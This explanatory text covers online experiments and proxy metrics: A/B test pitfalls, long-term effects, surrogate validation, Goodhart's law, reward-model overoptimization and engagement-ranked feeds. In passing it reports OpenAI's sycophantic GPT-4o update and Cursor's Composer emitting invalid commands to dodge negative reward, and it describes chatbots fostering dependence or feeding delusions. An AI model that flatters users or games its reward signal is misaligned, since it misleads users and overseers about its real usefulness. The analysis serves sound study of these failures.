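Retraining a chatbot can change its answers about ferns, tax and chest pain all at once, including in ways that nobody thought to measure, whereas a new ad layout mainly affects ads. If 1% of conversations concern health, the team needs about 100 times as many conversations in total to check health answers as precisely as it checks the average across all topics. Checking 50 topics separately also raises the same problem as testing many metrics.

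Users also change what they ask in response to the model. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives a worked example with invented numbers. One hundred people try each model, starting with a routine email. Those who get an unusable draft leave, those with an adequate one ask for another routine email, and those with an excellent one try something harder. The new model writes many more excellent drafts, but the company counts only whether a draft was usable.

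| | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Difficult emails among second requests | 10 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Usable drafts, second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average of both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good on both kinds of email, yet it loses the A/B test because people trust it with harder work. Conversely, a model could win by steering people towards easy requests. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the results for each kind of task alongside the overall score.

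The company can also run the same stored prompts through both models. If the new model's lead is large compared with how much requests are likely to shift and how unevenly it performs across tasks, the live test should rank the models the same way. Longer conversations don't always make the comparison more precise. In Li's mathematical model, when users and the AI react strongly enough to each other, small early differences and the variance both grow with every turn.

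Changes that pass separate tests can still cause problems when combined. A team may test a warmer tone, a memory of past conversations and a new reward model separately, then put all three into one release. Ten changes can form 1,024 combinations, counting the one with none of them. For interface features, software can assign each change independently and measure how they interact. Combinations of training changes are harder to test because each may require a separately trained model. At a minimum, the team needs to test the combined version as a new change.

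In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update, which flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have contributed to the sycophancy.

### How AI companies run tests now

MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* (2026) reports that Amplitude took over the Statsig brand and customers from OpenAI in May 2026, while the original team stayed at OpenAI. A competitor quoted in the article complained that Amplitude had acquired the code without the talent. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, now leads areas including advertising and growth at OpenAI, and joined Amplitude's board in October.

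Amplitude's chief executive, Skates, argues in *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership* that AI lets teams write code faster than they can measure its effects. Companies have also started to automate the choice of what to test. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes changes to recommendation systems. Each round of live tests used 10% of traffic, with a control group of the same size. Amplitude says Wave can cut the time needed to improve a product from about a month to one or two days.

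Faster tests make the errors above more likely. If an agent tests 100 useless changes, two or three will appear to be improvements at the usual significance threshold. A company that replaces a model after five hours, as Cursor can, has no time for a two-week test of each update. It has to check each one offline, but can use longer tests to measure the combined effect of many updates.

### Whether users should consent

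Most people in an A/B test don't know they are in one. Companies usually rely on general terms of service rather than asking permission for each test. The best-known dispute concerns Facebook, which for one week in January 2012 showed some people fewer positive or negative posts in their feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that, in this study of 689,003 users, people's own posts shifted very slightly in the same emotional direction as their feeds. They argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. After a public outcry, the journal's editors published a note of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. They also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects.

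Defenders of routine testing point out that companies already change products without asking users, and that a test exposes fewer people to a bad change than an immediate launch would. Asking for consent each time would also be impractical for a company that runs thousands of tests a year, and the people who agreed might differ from those who refused. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found in 16 studies that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. This suggests that people object partly to experimenting itself rather than to the risk.

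The defence is weaker when a company has reason to expect one version to hurt people. Bing deliberately slowed its pages for 20% of users, but each person lost only a fraction of a second per search. A chatbot company that made its model more flattering to see whether lonely users came back more often would be exposing people to a much more serious risk without their agreement. General notice and an opt-out may be enough for ordinary product changes, but a test that deliberately varies emotional pressure, or that could foreseeably cause serious harm, needs independent review and specific consent.

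## Measuring effects that outlast the test

A two-week test shows how people respond during their first two weeks with a change, but their behaviour can keep shifting for months. People may try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, which engineers call a novelty effect. They also form habits and learn to ignore things that waste their time, and some leave long after the change that first annoyed them.

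*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities knew about effects that outlast a test. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Other effects grow over time. For example, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily use. If that effect follows an exponential curve, a team would see only about 28% of it on day 14 (1 − 0.5^(14/30) ≈ 0.28).

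Effects change direction less often. Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare, and a Microsoft team could not find an experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. But companies usually stop a test early if the first results are very bad, so they may never learn whether users would have come to accept the change.

The known cases where an early effect later reversed often involve the quality of what people see. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or sensational. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group without the change.

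Facebook had a similar result when it sent some users only their most relevant notifications. These users spent less time on the service at first. According to Meta's *Notifications* (2023), the analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the test running for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended higher than in the control group. Meta's explanation is that people who were interrupted less opened the app more often of their own accord.

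### Google's study of ad blindness

People who keep seeing poor ads become less likely to click on any ad, an effect known as ad blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured it on Google's search pages and explain their method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

The obvious method is to show one group more ads for several months and watch how the difference in clicks develops. But that difference combines the immediate effect of having more ads on the page with whatever users have learned. The immediate effect also shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the ad system, and even small shifts can be larger than the learned effect. The team found it basically impossible to correct for them statistically, so it changed the design of the experiment:

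1. Both groups first see the same ads, to confirm that they behave alike.
2. For several months, one group gets the current version and the other gets the changed version.
3. Both groups then see the same ads again.

In the third stage, the groups differ only in their past experience. If the people who previously saw more ads now click 5% less often on identical pages, they have become 5% less willing to click.

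This design produces no result until the months of treatment are over, so the team added another group. Each day, Google randomly chose new users from a large pool that normally saw the current version, and showed them the changed version for that day only. These users and the long-term group saw the same version that day, so the difference between them showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

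In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click gradually settled at a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. This shift was driven by the quality of the ads they had seen, which the team measured by each ad's relevance and the page it led to. Good ads could make people more willing to click, an effect the team called sightedness.

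Google identified users by cookies, which are small files stored in a browser. Many people delete their cookies, so the results might have reflected something unusual about browsers that keep them for months. Hohnhold and colleagues considered this unlikely, because such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicted the results. They also found that stronger treatments had larger effects.

Each study usually took about three months and produced one data point, so the team kept its predictive model simple. The model used ad quality, which Google could measure in a short test, to predict how much users would learn to click or ignore ads. It worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ad system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

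Google then included these predictions in the metric it used to make decisions. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% during a short test, so they look worth adding, but the model predicts that users will eventually click 8% less often. If nothing else changes, long-term revenue will be 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its old level, a loss of 3.4%.

In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. It also found strong learned effects on smartphones, and cut the number of ads on mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

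### Holdouts and their costs

To measure the combined effect of many launches, companies also use a holdout, a group of users who do not receive a set of changes for a long time. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used Facebook's holdout to study advertising over nine years, because people can be slow to adjust their behaviour.

A holdout can also show whether an existing protection is worth keeping. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed whose ranking took less account of quality. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active overall. A one-month test would therefore have made the quality signals look like a mistake. Of the signals Facebook removed, those against clickbait and pages built mainly to show ads mattered most.

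Holdouts require engineers to keep an old version working, and users in the holdout group miss improvements. A company should not withhold an urgent safety fix just to preserve the comparison. Holdouts also measure only the combined effect of many changes, so if thirty launches together lower retention, the company still has to find out which ones are responsible.

The analysis must include people who leave. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated a streaming service that adds ads between streams. More users left, and the total number of clicks the company could expect in future fell. The change still looked harmless when measured by clicks per active user, which rose in the first week and later returned almost to normal.

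### Predicting the long term from early measures

Most teams can't wait months for each decision, so they use surrogates, which are short-term measures that predict a long-term outcome. A company might use last year's data to fit a formula that predicts six-month retention from users' clicks, visits and reactions in their first week. It then applies the formula to both groups in a new test and compares the predictions.

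*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work:

- **Surrogacy.** Among users with the same early measures, knowing which version they got tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome. The whole effect of the change must therefore pass through the early measures.
- **Comparability.** The early measures and the long-term outcome must be related in the same way in the old data and in the new test.

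If the formula comes from ordinary logs, there must also be no unmeasured cause, such as users' free time, that affects both the early measures and the outcome.

These conditions are hard to meet. A permanent change usually violates the first because it keeps affecting users after the test ends. Teams can violate the second by pursuing the surrogate directly. For example, if engagement on day 7 has always predicted engagement on day 60, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the day-7 figure without making anyone more likely to stay.

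The simplest surrogate is the early value of the long-term measure itself, such as the change in daily users after one week. The experts in Sigerson's workshop agreed that it is often hard to beat. Netflix tested more elaborate predictions on 200 past A/B tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with the 63-day outcomes 95% of the time, but that only 79% of the launches they recommended would also have been recommended on the 63-day results. The overall agreement can be higher than the precision if most tests lead to no launch either way.

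### Why correlation across users does not validate a proxy

Companies often justify a proxy by showing that users who score higher on it also stay longer. This evidence is not enough, as an invented example shows. A chatbot has equal numbers of light and heavy users. Its owner makes it ask for a reaction after every answer. Everyone gives one more reaction a week, but the requests annoy them, and retention falls by three percentage points in both groups.

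| | Reactions per week, current version | Six-month retention, current version | Reactions per week, changed version | Six-month retention, changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 1 | 40% | 2 | 37% |
| Heavy users | 5 | 80% | 6 | 77% |
| Average | 3 | 60% | 4 | 57% |

In the current version, each extra weekly reaction is associated with retention that is ten percentage points higher. A team that assumed reactions cause retention would expect the change to raise retention from 60% to 70%, but retention falls to 57%.

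Reactions correlate with retention because heavy users need the chatbot more, so they react more and stay longer. Asking light users for reactions doesn't increase their need for the chatbot. Reactions therefore fail as a surrogate for retention here. The old pattern predicts 50% retention for people who give two reactions a week, but light users of the changed version give two a week and have 37% retention.

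Checking the correlation again after launch would not reveal the mistake, because heavy users still react more and stay longer, and the difference is still ten points per reaction. The same objection applies to the correlation Meta found between heart reactions and retention.

The music service Pandora ran a 21-month randomised experiment on the number of ads. Sigerson and colleagues report that when researchers estimated the long-term effects without using the random assignment, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

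### Choosing proxies from many past experiments

A company can instead check whether changes that raised a proxy in past experiments also raised the long-term outcome. This is much better evidence, but chance can make the two look related when they aren't.

Suppose the chatbot's owner tests a change that does nothing, and by chance 52% of the people in the changed group are heavy users. That group will average 3.08 reactions and 60.8% retention, compared with 3 and 60% in a balanced control group. Both measures appear to improve, again by ten points of retention per reaction. Many such tests would therefore show the same misleading correlation that appears across users. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) describes this problem in 96 comparisons at Netflix.

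One remedy is to randomly split the users in each past experiment into two groups. Analysts use one group to decide which version the proxy would have chosen, and the other to measure how that version affected the long-term outcome. A chance excess of heavy users in the first group then doesn't affect the measurement in the second.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, used this method on 123 past tests at Netflix. They estimated that a new proxy and launch rule would have increased the total gain in the company's main long-term measure by 33%. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence was only suggestive. Netflix adopted the rule because the possible gain was large and the change was easy to make.

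The best proxy also depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. The noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect on the proxy, and the signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies across experiments.

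Suppose one proxy, return visits, has an r of 0.9 and, in a small test, a noise-to-signal ratio of 8. Another, clicks, has an r of 0.6 and a ratio of 0.5. Dividing r by √(1 + ratio) gives return visits a score of 0.9/√9 = 0.30 and clicks a score of 0.6/√1.5 ≈ 0.49, so clicks are the better guide. A test with 16 times as many users divides both ratios by 16. Return visits then score about 0.73 and clicks about 0.59, so return visits become the better guide.

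Tripuraneni and colleagues developed the method for a recommendation system with 307 past tests. They acknowledge that it makes a strong assumption, that the next experiment resembles the earlier ones. A proxy learned from notification tests, for example, could mislead a team that is changing a ranking algorithm. A chatbot company may also have few long experiments to learn from.

### Whether retention measures benefit

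All these methods need a long-term outcome to predict, and companies usually choose a business measure such as retention or revenue. Retention has an advantage over clicks as evidence of benefit because people have had time to discover that a product isn't worth using. In the Google and Facebook examples, people could respond to poor ads or too many notifications by clicking less or staying away.

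People return to a product because it helps them, but also out of habit, because their files are there, or because their employer chose it. Some become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A longer test doesn't separate these reasons from benefit, because a habit that someone regrets can still raise retention after two years. A useful product can also lose users by succeeding, as when a student learns algebra and no longer needs a tutor.

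Retention is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as proof of success. An unexpected fall is a reason to look for a problem, but a rise needs other evidence to show that users benefited. A tutoring company could test whether students solve problems better without the chatbot's help. Other companies could ask users some weeks later whether the time was well spent and whether they would like to use the product less, although people may defend a habit that harms them. With users' consent, a company could also randomly assign some of them to take a break, then compare their sleep, work and mood with those of people who kept using the product.

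## Estimating how hard a proxy can be pushed

Retention, like every other proxy, can stop tracking benefit if a company pursues it hard enough. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

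A company can't tell from the law how soon a measure will fail, or how badly. Some proxies keep improving a product however hard a company optimises for them, while others stop helping or start to do harm. The result depends on the proxy's errors, what it leaves out, and how strongly the company selects for it.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

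- Regressional: a high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. This probably explains the Bing test whose gain in satisfaction disappeared when the team repeated it with more traffic.
- Extremal: the proxy reaches a range where the usual pattern no longer holds. For most people, sending more messages may be a sign that a chatbot is useful. It is a bad sign in someone who sends tens of thousands within months while the chatbot feeds their delusions.
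- Causal: the company changes the proxy without changing the outcome. Microsoft's Office Online team, for instance, could have won back clicks on its purchase links by hiding the price again, without selling any more.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. If a feed ranks posts by clicks, publishers have a reason to write clickbait.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at its highest scores. It is also the easiest effect to calculate.

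### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose a company generates several answers to a question and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The score is the answer's true value plus independent noise. The true value and the noise each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2. The formula for its true value appears in a proof by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

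expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's true value is about 1.1. For the best of 100, the score is about 3.5 and the true value is about 1.8. Half the apparent gain is noise, but choosing from 100 answers still gives a better result than choosing from 10. Each further tenfold increase helps a little less.

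*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a team can use the formula to discount its scores. The discount matters most when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one version scores 3 in a small test with a noise variance of 3, and another scores 2 in a large test with a noise variance of 0.5. Their expected true values are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and 2 × 1/1.5 ≈ 1.33, so the version with the lower score is the better choice.

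### When large errors are common

The calculation relies on very large errors being extremely rare. If errors are normally distributed, an answer is unlikely to get a huge score through noise alone, but if their distribution is heavy-tailed, extreme errors are common enough to account for most of the highest scores.

Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring software and gets an enormous score whatever its quality. These faulty scores also vary so much that, if several answers trigger the fault, their quality has almost no effect on which one scores highest.

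| Candidates | Winner's score, normal noise only | True value, normal noise only | True value, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The chance that no candidate triggers the fault is 90% among 100 candidates, 37% among 1,000, and almost zero among 10,000. The company then generates 10,000 answers and ends up with one no better than a random pick.

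Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They consider a company that accepts only outputs above a certain score and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value, then:

- The expected true value returns to its ordinary average if the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one.
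- The expected true value rises without limit if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential curve and the true value has no upper limit.

An exponential error lies between these cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the true value must lie between 0 and 1, it rises to a plateau and stays there.

A high correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. For errors that follow a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful, where ρ is the correlation. That share is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the example with normal noise, picking the best of 1,000 still helps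 even though the correlation is only 0.71.

The errors may also depend on the true value. For instance, clicks may overstate an article's value most when the article is empty and the headline sensational. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that the true value still rises with stronger selection despite this dependence if the true value and the error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more. They also constructed a case with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where the true value is lowest. In that case, stronger selection pushes the true value towards its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random.

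Evidence on which case applies to reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the gains were small. These results are mildly reassuring, but they measured the scores rather than the errors, and neither model was large.

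A company can check its own proxy by asking experts to grade outputs sampled from the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of proxy scores. If quality stops improving between two of these groups, stronger selection is unlikely to help. The check covers only outputs that the current version produces, and further training may lead the system to produce different ones.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy with no noise can still do harm if it omits something that competes with what it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100.

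The company's proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table uses invented figures for such a feed and assumes that no quality can fall below zero.

| | Start | Midway | Proxy at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| **Proxy** | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| **True value** | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

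The trade is a good one at first, because reducing diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the limit (49 − 36), enough to raise revenue from 1 to 3.7. Midway, all four qualities are equally worth increasing, and any further shift towards revenue and engagement makes the feed worse, although the proxy keeps rising. By the end, the feed is worse than it was at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value can eventually fall below any given level under these conditions:

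1. More of each quality is better, but each uses up a shared resource.
2. The system fully maximises a fixed proxy that omits at least one quality.
3. A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every quality can produce this condition.
4. At least one omitted quality can fall far enough.

The table's minimum of zero limits the damage. A real feed may have no such minimum, since a community can become actively hostile.

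A larger A/B test would not reveal this problem, because it would only measure revenue and engagement more precisely. The company could update the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the true value keeps improving if the proxy always includes the qualities currently most worth increasing, and if the system moves slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources. In the example, the company would have to notice midway that diversity and well-being had become as valuable as revenue, which is hard if it doesn't measure them.

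### How far reward models can be trusted

Engineers had often seen language models get worse after too much training against a reward model, but collecting enough human ratings to measure the effect carefully was too expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models against these proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

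The distance d measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over many answers written by the optimised model, where p is an answer's probability under that model and q is its probability under the original. It is zero if nothing has changed.

When a company picks the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. It is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 3.6 for 100. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas described the gain in gold score:

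- Best of n: gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly the benefit shrinks. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best of n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 10 gives a gain of 0.83, and choosing from 60,000 only 0.66. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and falls back to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

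Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

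Companies can also collect new ratings and retrain the reward model between rounds of optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting optimisation into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gain, if α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to the total distance d. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds covering the same total distance would raise the gain from 1.36 to about 2.30. They did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

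KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods push on a proxy, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further from the original than best of n does for the same improvement. A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an extremely high reward while staying very close to the original and being no more useful than it.

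Later work supports the rise-and-fall pattern more strongly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

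Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true values of different answers are independent and normal:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further can't raise this limit. The company needs more data to raise it, but the returns diminish quickly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

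Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of ln M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, although ln M explained about as much with the smallest reward model. They chose among or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new language model on the scores.

Both sets of experiments used a reward model in place of people, so they leave out any gap between what raters choose and what is good for them. This gap may be large for ordinary users, who may give a thumbs-up to flattery. A company that checks its reward model against more ratings from the same users could then keep seeing improvement after the real benefit has peaked.

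### Comparing the pressure from tests and training

The same signal exerts different amounts of pressure depending on how a company uses it.

| Use of the signal | What the company selects from | What limits the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One A/B test | Two versions | Someone has to propose the change |
| A year of A/B tests | Thousands of proposed changes | Few proposals win, and teams use different metrics |
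| Best of n | n answers to each question | The current model has to be able to write the answer |
| Reinforcement learning | Any behaviour that training can reach | How long the company trains and how far it lets the model move |

The decision whether to launch after an A/B test conveys at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. If only 12% of tests win, as at Spotify, the average is about 0.53 bits, so ten thousand tests a year would convey about 5,300 bits. By comparison, a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, 90% of them positive, can convey up to 470,000 bits.

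This suggests that A/B testing alone poses little danger, because a test can't select manipulative behaviour unless a proposed change produces it. Reinforcement learning, however, can find behaviour that nobody proposed, such as the invalid commands that Cursor's Composer used to avoid a negative reward.

But counting bits exaggerates the difference. Many ratings repeat the same information, and the limit derived by Aouad and colleagues grows very slowly with more data. The effects of successive launches, however, can add up.

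Suppose each proposed change to a chatbot has a small random effect on how helpful it is and an independent effect, of the same typical size, on how emotionally dependent users become. Helpfulness and dependence raise retention equally, and the company launches every change that raises retention. Each test then increases dependence by an average of 0.28 times the typical effect of one change, which adds up to about 280 times that effect after 1,000 tests. If the company launched half the changes at random, dependence would typically drift by only about 22 times the effect, in either direction. If it launched only the 12% of changes that raised retention most, the total increase would still be about 140 times the effect.

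In this example, users could become dependent without anyone proposing it. But the calculation assumes that effects add up, that the company measures them exactly, and that engineers keep finding similar ideas. Real tests are noisier, later changes may undo earlier ones, and guardrail metrics may block some of the harm.

On the other hand, engineers use A/B test results for more than launch decisions. They see which metrics moved and propose more changes like the ones that did well, and AI agents can now do this much faster. Companies also use A/B tests to choose between models already trained on user signals, which combines both kinds of pressure.

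A single test therefore pushes only weakly on a metric, but thousands of decisions based on the same metric can add up to a strong push. If each launch slightly increases users' dependence on the system, reviewing launches separately would miss the increase every time. A holdout group that doesn't receive the changes could reveal the total increase, provided the company measures more than the metric it uses to choose launches.

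## Ranking a feed by predicted engagement

Each time someone opens a social media app, its ranking system picks a few dozen posts from a much larger pool and puts those with the highest predicted engagement at the top. A product team may use a proxy like this to choose between two versions every few weeks, but a large feed applies the same formula billions of times a day, so a small error in the formula affects what everyone sees.

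### From candidates to a ranked feed

Most large feeds follow roughly these steps:

1. Software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. Twitter's engineers wrote in 2023 that their system picked about 1,500 from hundreds of millions.
2. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking a post or replying to it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set.
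4. It adds the results to give each post a score.
5. It sorts the posts by score and applies some final rules, for example to stop one account from filling the screen.
6. It records which posts it showed, where they appeared and what the user did.
7. Engineers retrain the prediction model on these records.

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. With only likes and comments, the score would be:

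score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, and the model makes these invented predictions for one user:

| | Friend's holiday photo | Angry post about a school closure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a comment has a weight of 5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Score if a comment has a weight of 30 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

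The photo comes first if a comment's weight is below 7, and the angry post comes first if it is above 7. The predictions are the same either way and may be perfectly accurate. Retraining can improve the predictions but can't correct the weights, because how many likes a comment is worth can't be learned from the logs. People at the company have to decide that, with help from surveys and A/B tests.

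A rare action can dominate the score if its weight is large enough. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies recorded in the study. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, if reposts counted the same as likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score (27 × 0.068 = 1.84, against 0.93 for everything else).

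### Correcting clicks for position

The records from step 6 don't show what people would have chosen from the whole pool. As in search, people click more on whatever appears first, partly because many never scroll further down. Engineers call this position bias, and a simple model of it is:

click rate = chance of looking at that position × click rate among people who look

To estimate the first factor, a company can shuffle the order of posts on a small share of visits. If the same posts get half as many clicks in third place as in first, people are probably half as likely to look there. The company can then divide each post's click rate by that figure. In this invented example, the correction reverses the order of three posts:

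| Post | Position | Times shown | Clicks | Raw click rate | Chance of a look, compared with first place | Corrected click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| B | 3 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 50% | 12% |
| C | 8 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 20% | 15% |

A model trained on the raw rates would keep post A at the top, although post C appealed most to the people who noticed it. The corrected figure for C is uncertain because dividing by 20% multiplies the random error by five, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 20%. The method also assumes that position affects only whether people notice a post, but some may click on the first post because they trust the ranking.

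Engineers can build the correction into the prediction model instead. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes such a design for YouTube's recommendations. During training, a small separate part of the model learns how a video's position affects clicks. The system then ignores position when it ranks videos.

Neither method helps with a post that the system never showed, since a post with no views gets no clicks whether or not users would have clicked on it. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that tweets with no likes were 88% less visible in ranked timelines than in a neutral selection. The ranking may have correctly hidden dull tweets, but the audit counted likes weeks after publication, so some tweets may have had no likes because hardly anyone saw them.

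### How a ranker narrows its own data

When a model learns from the results of its own ranking, an early mistake can become permanent. Suppose a new user would click on 10% of cookery posts and 15% of gardening posts. The feed shows her 20 of each. She clicks on two cookery posts and, by chance, only one gardening post. The model now estimates her click rate at 10% for cookery and 5% for gardening, so it shows her only cookery.

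More data won't correct the mistake, because the feed no longer shows her gardening posts. Its estimate for gardening stays at 5%, while she keeps clicking on about 10% of the cookery posts, as predicted. With a true rate of 15%, a user clicks on at most one of 20 posts about 18% of the time. If the feed tried 30 topics that she liked this much, it would drop about five by chance.

Recommender engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's output changes the data from which it learns. The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some posts without the highest predicted scores in order to learn about them. One method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each score. After only 20 views, the estimate for gardening has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 5 percentage points. Adding twice that raises its score from about 5% to about 15%, while cookery,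 after 1,000 views, rises only from 10% to about 12%. The feed therefore shows gardening again, and its bonus shrinks as more data arrive.

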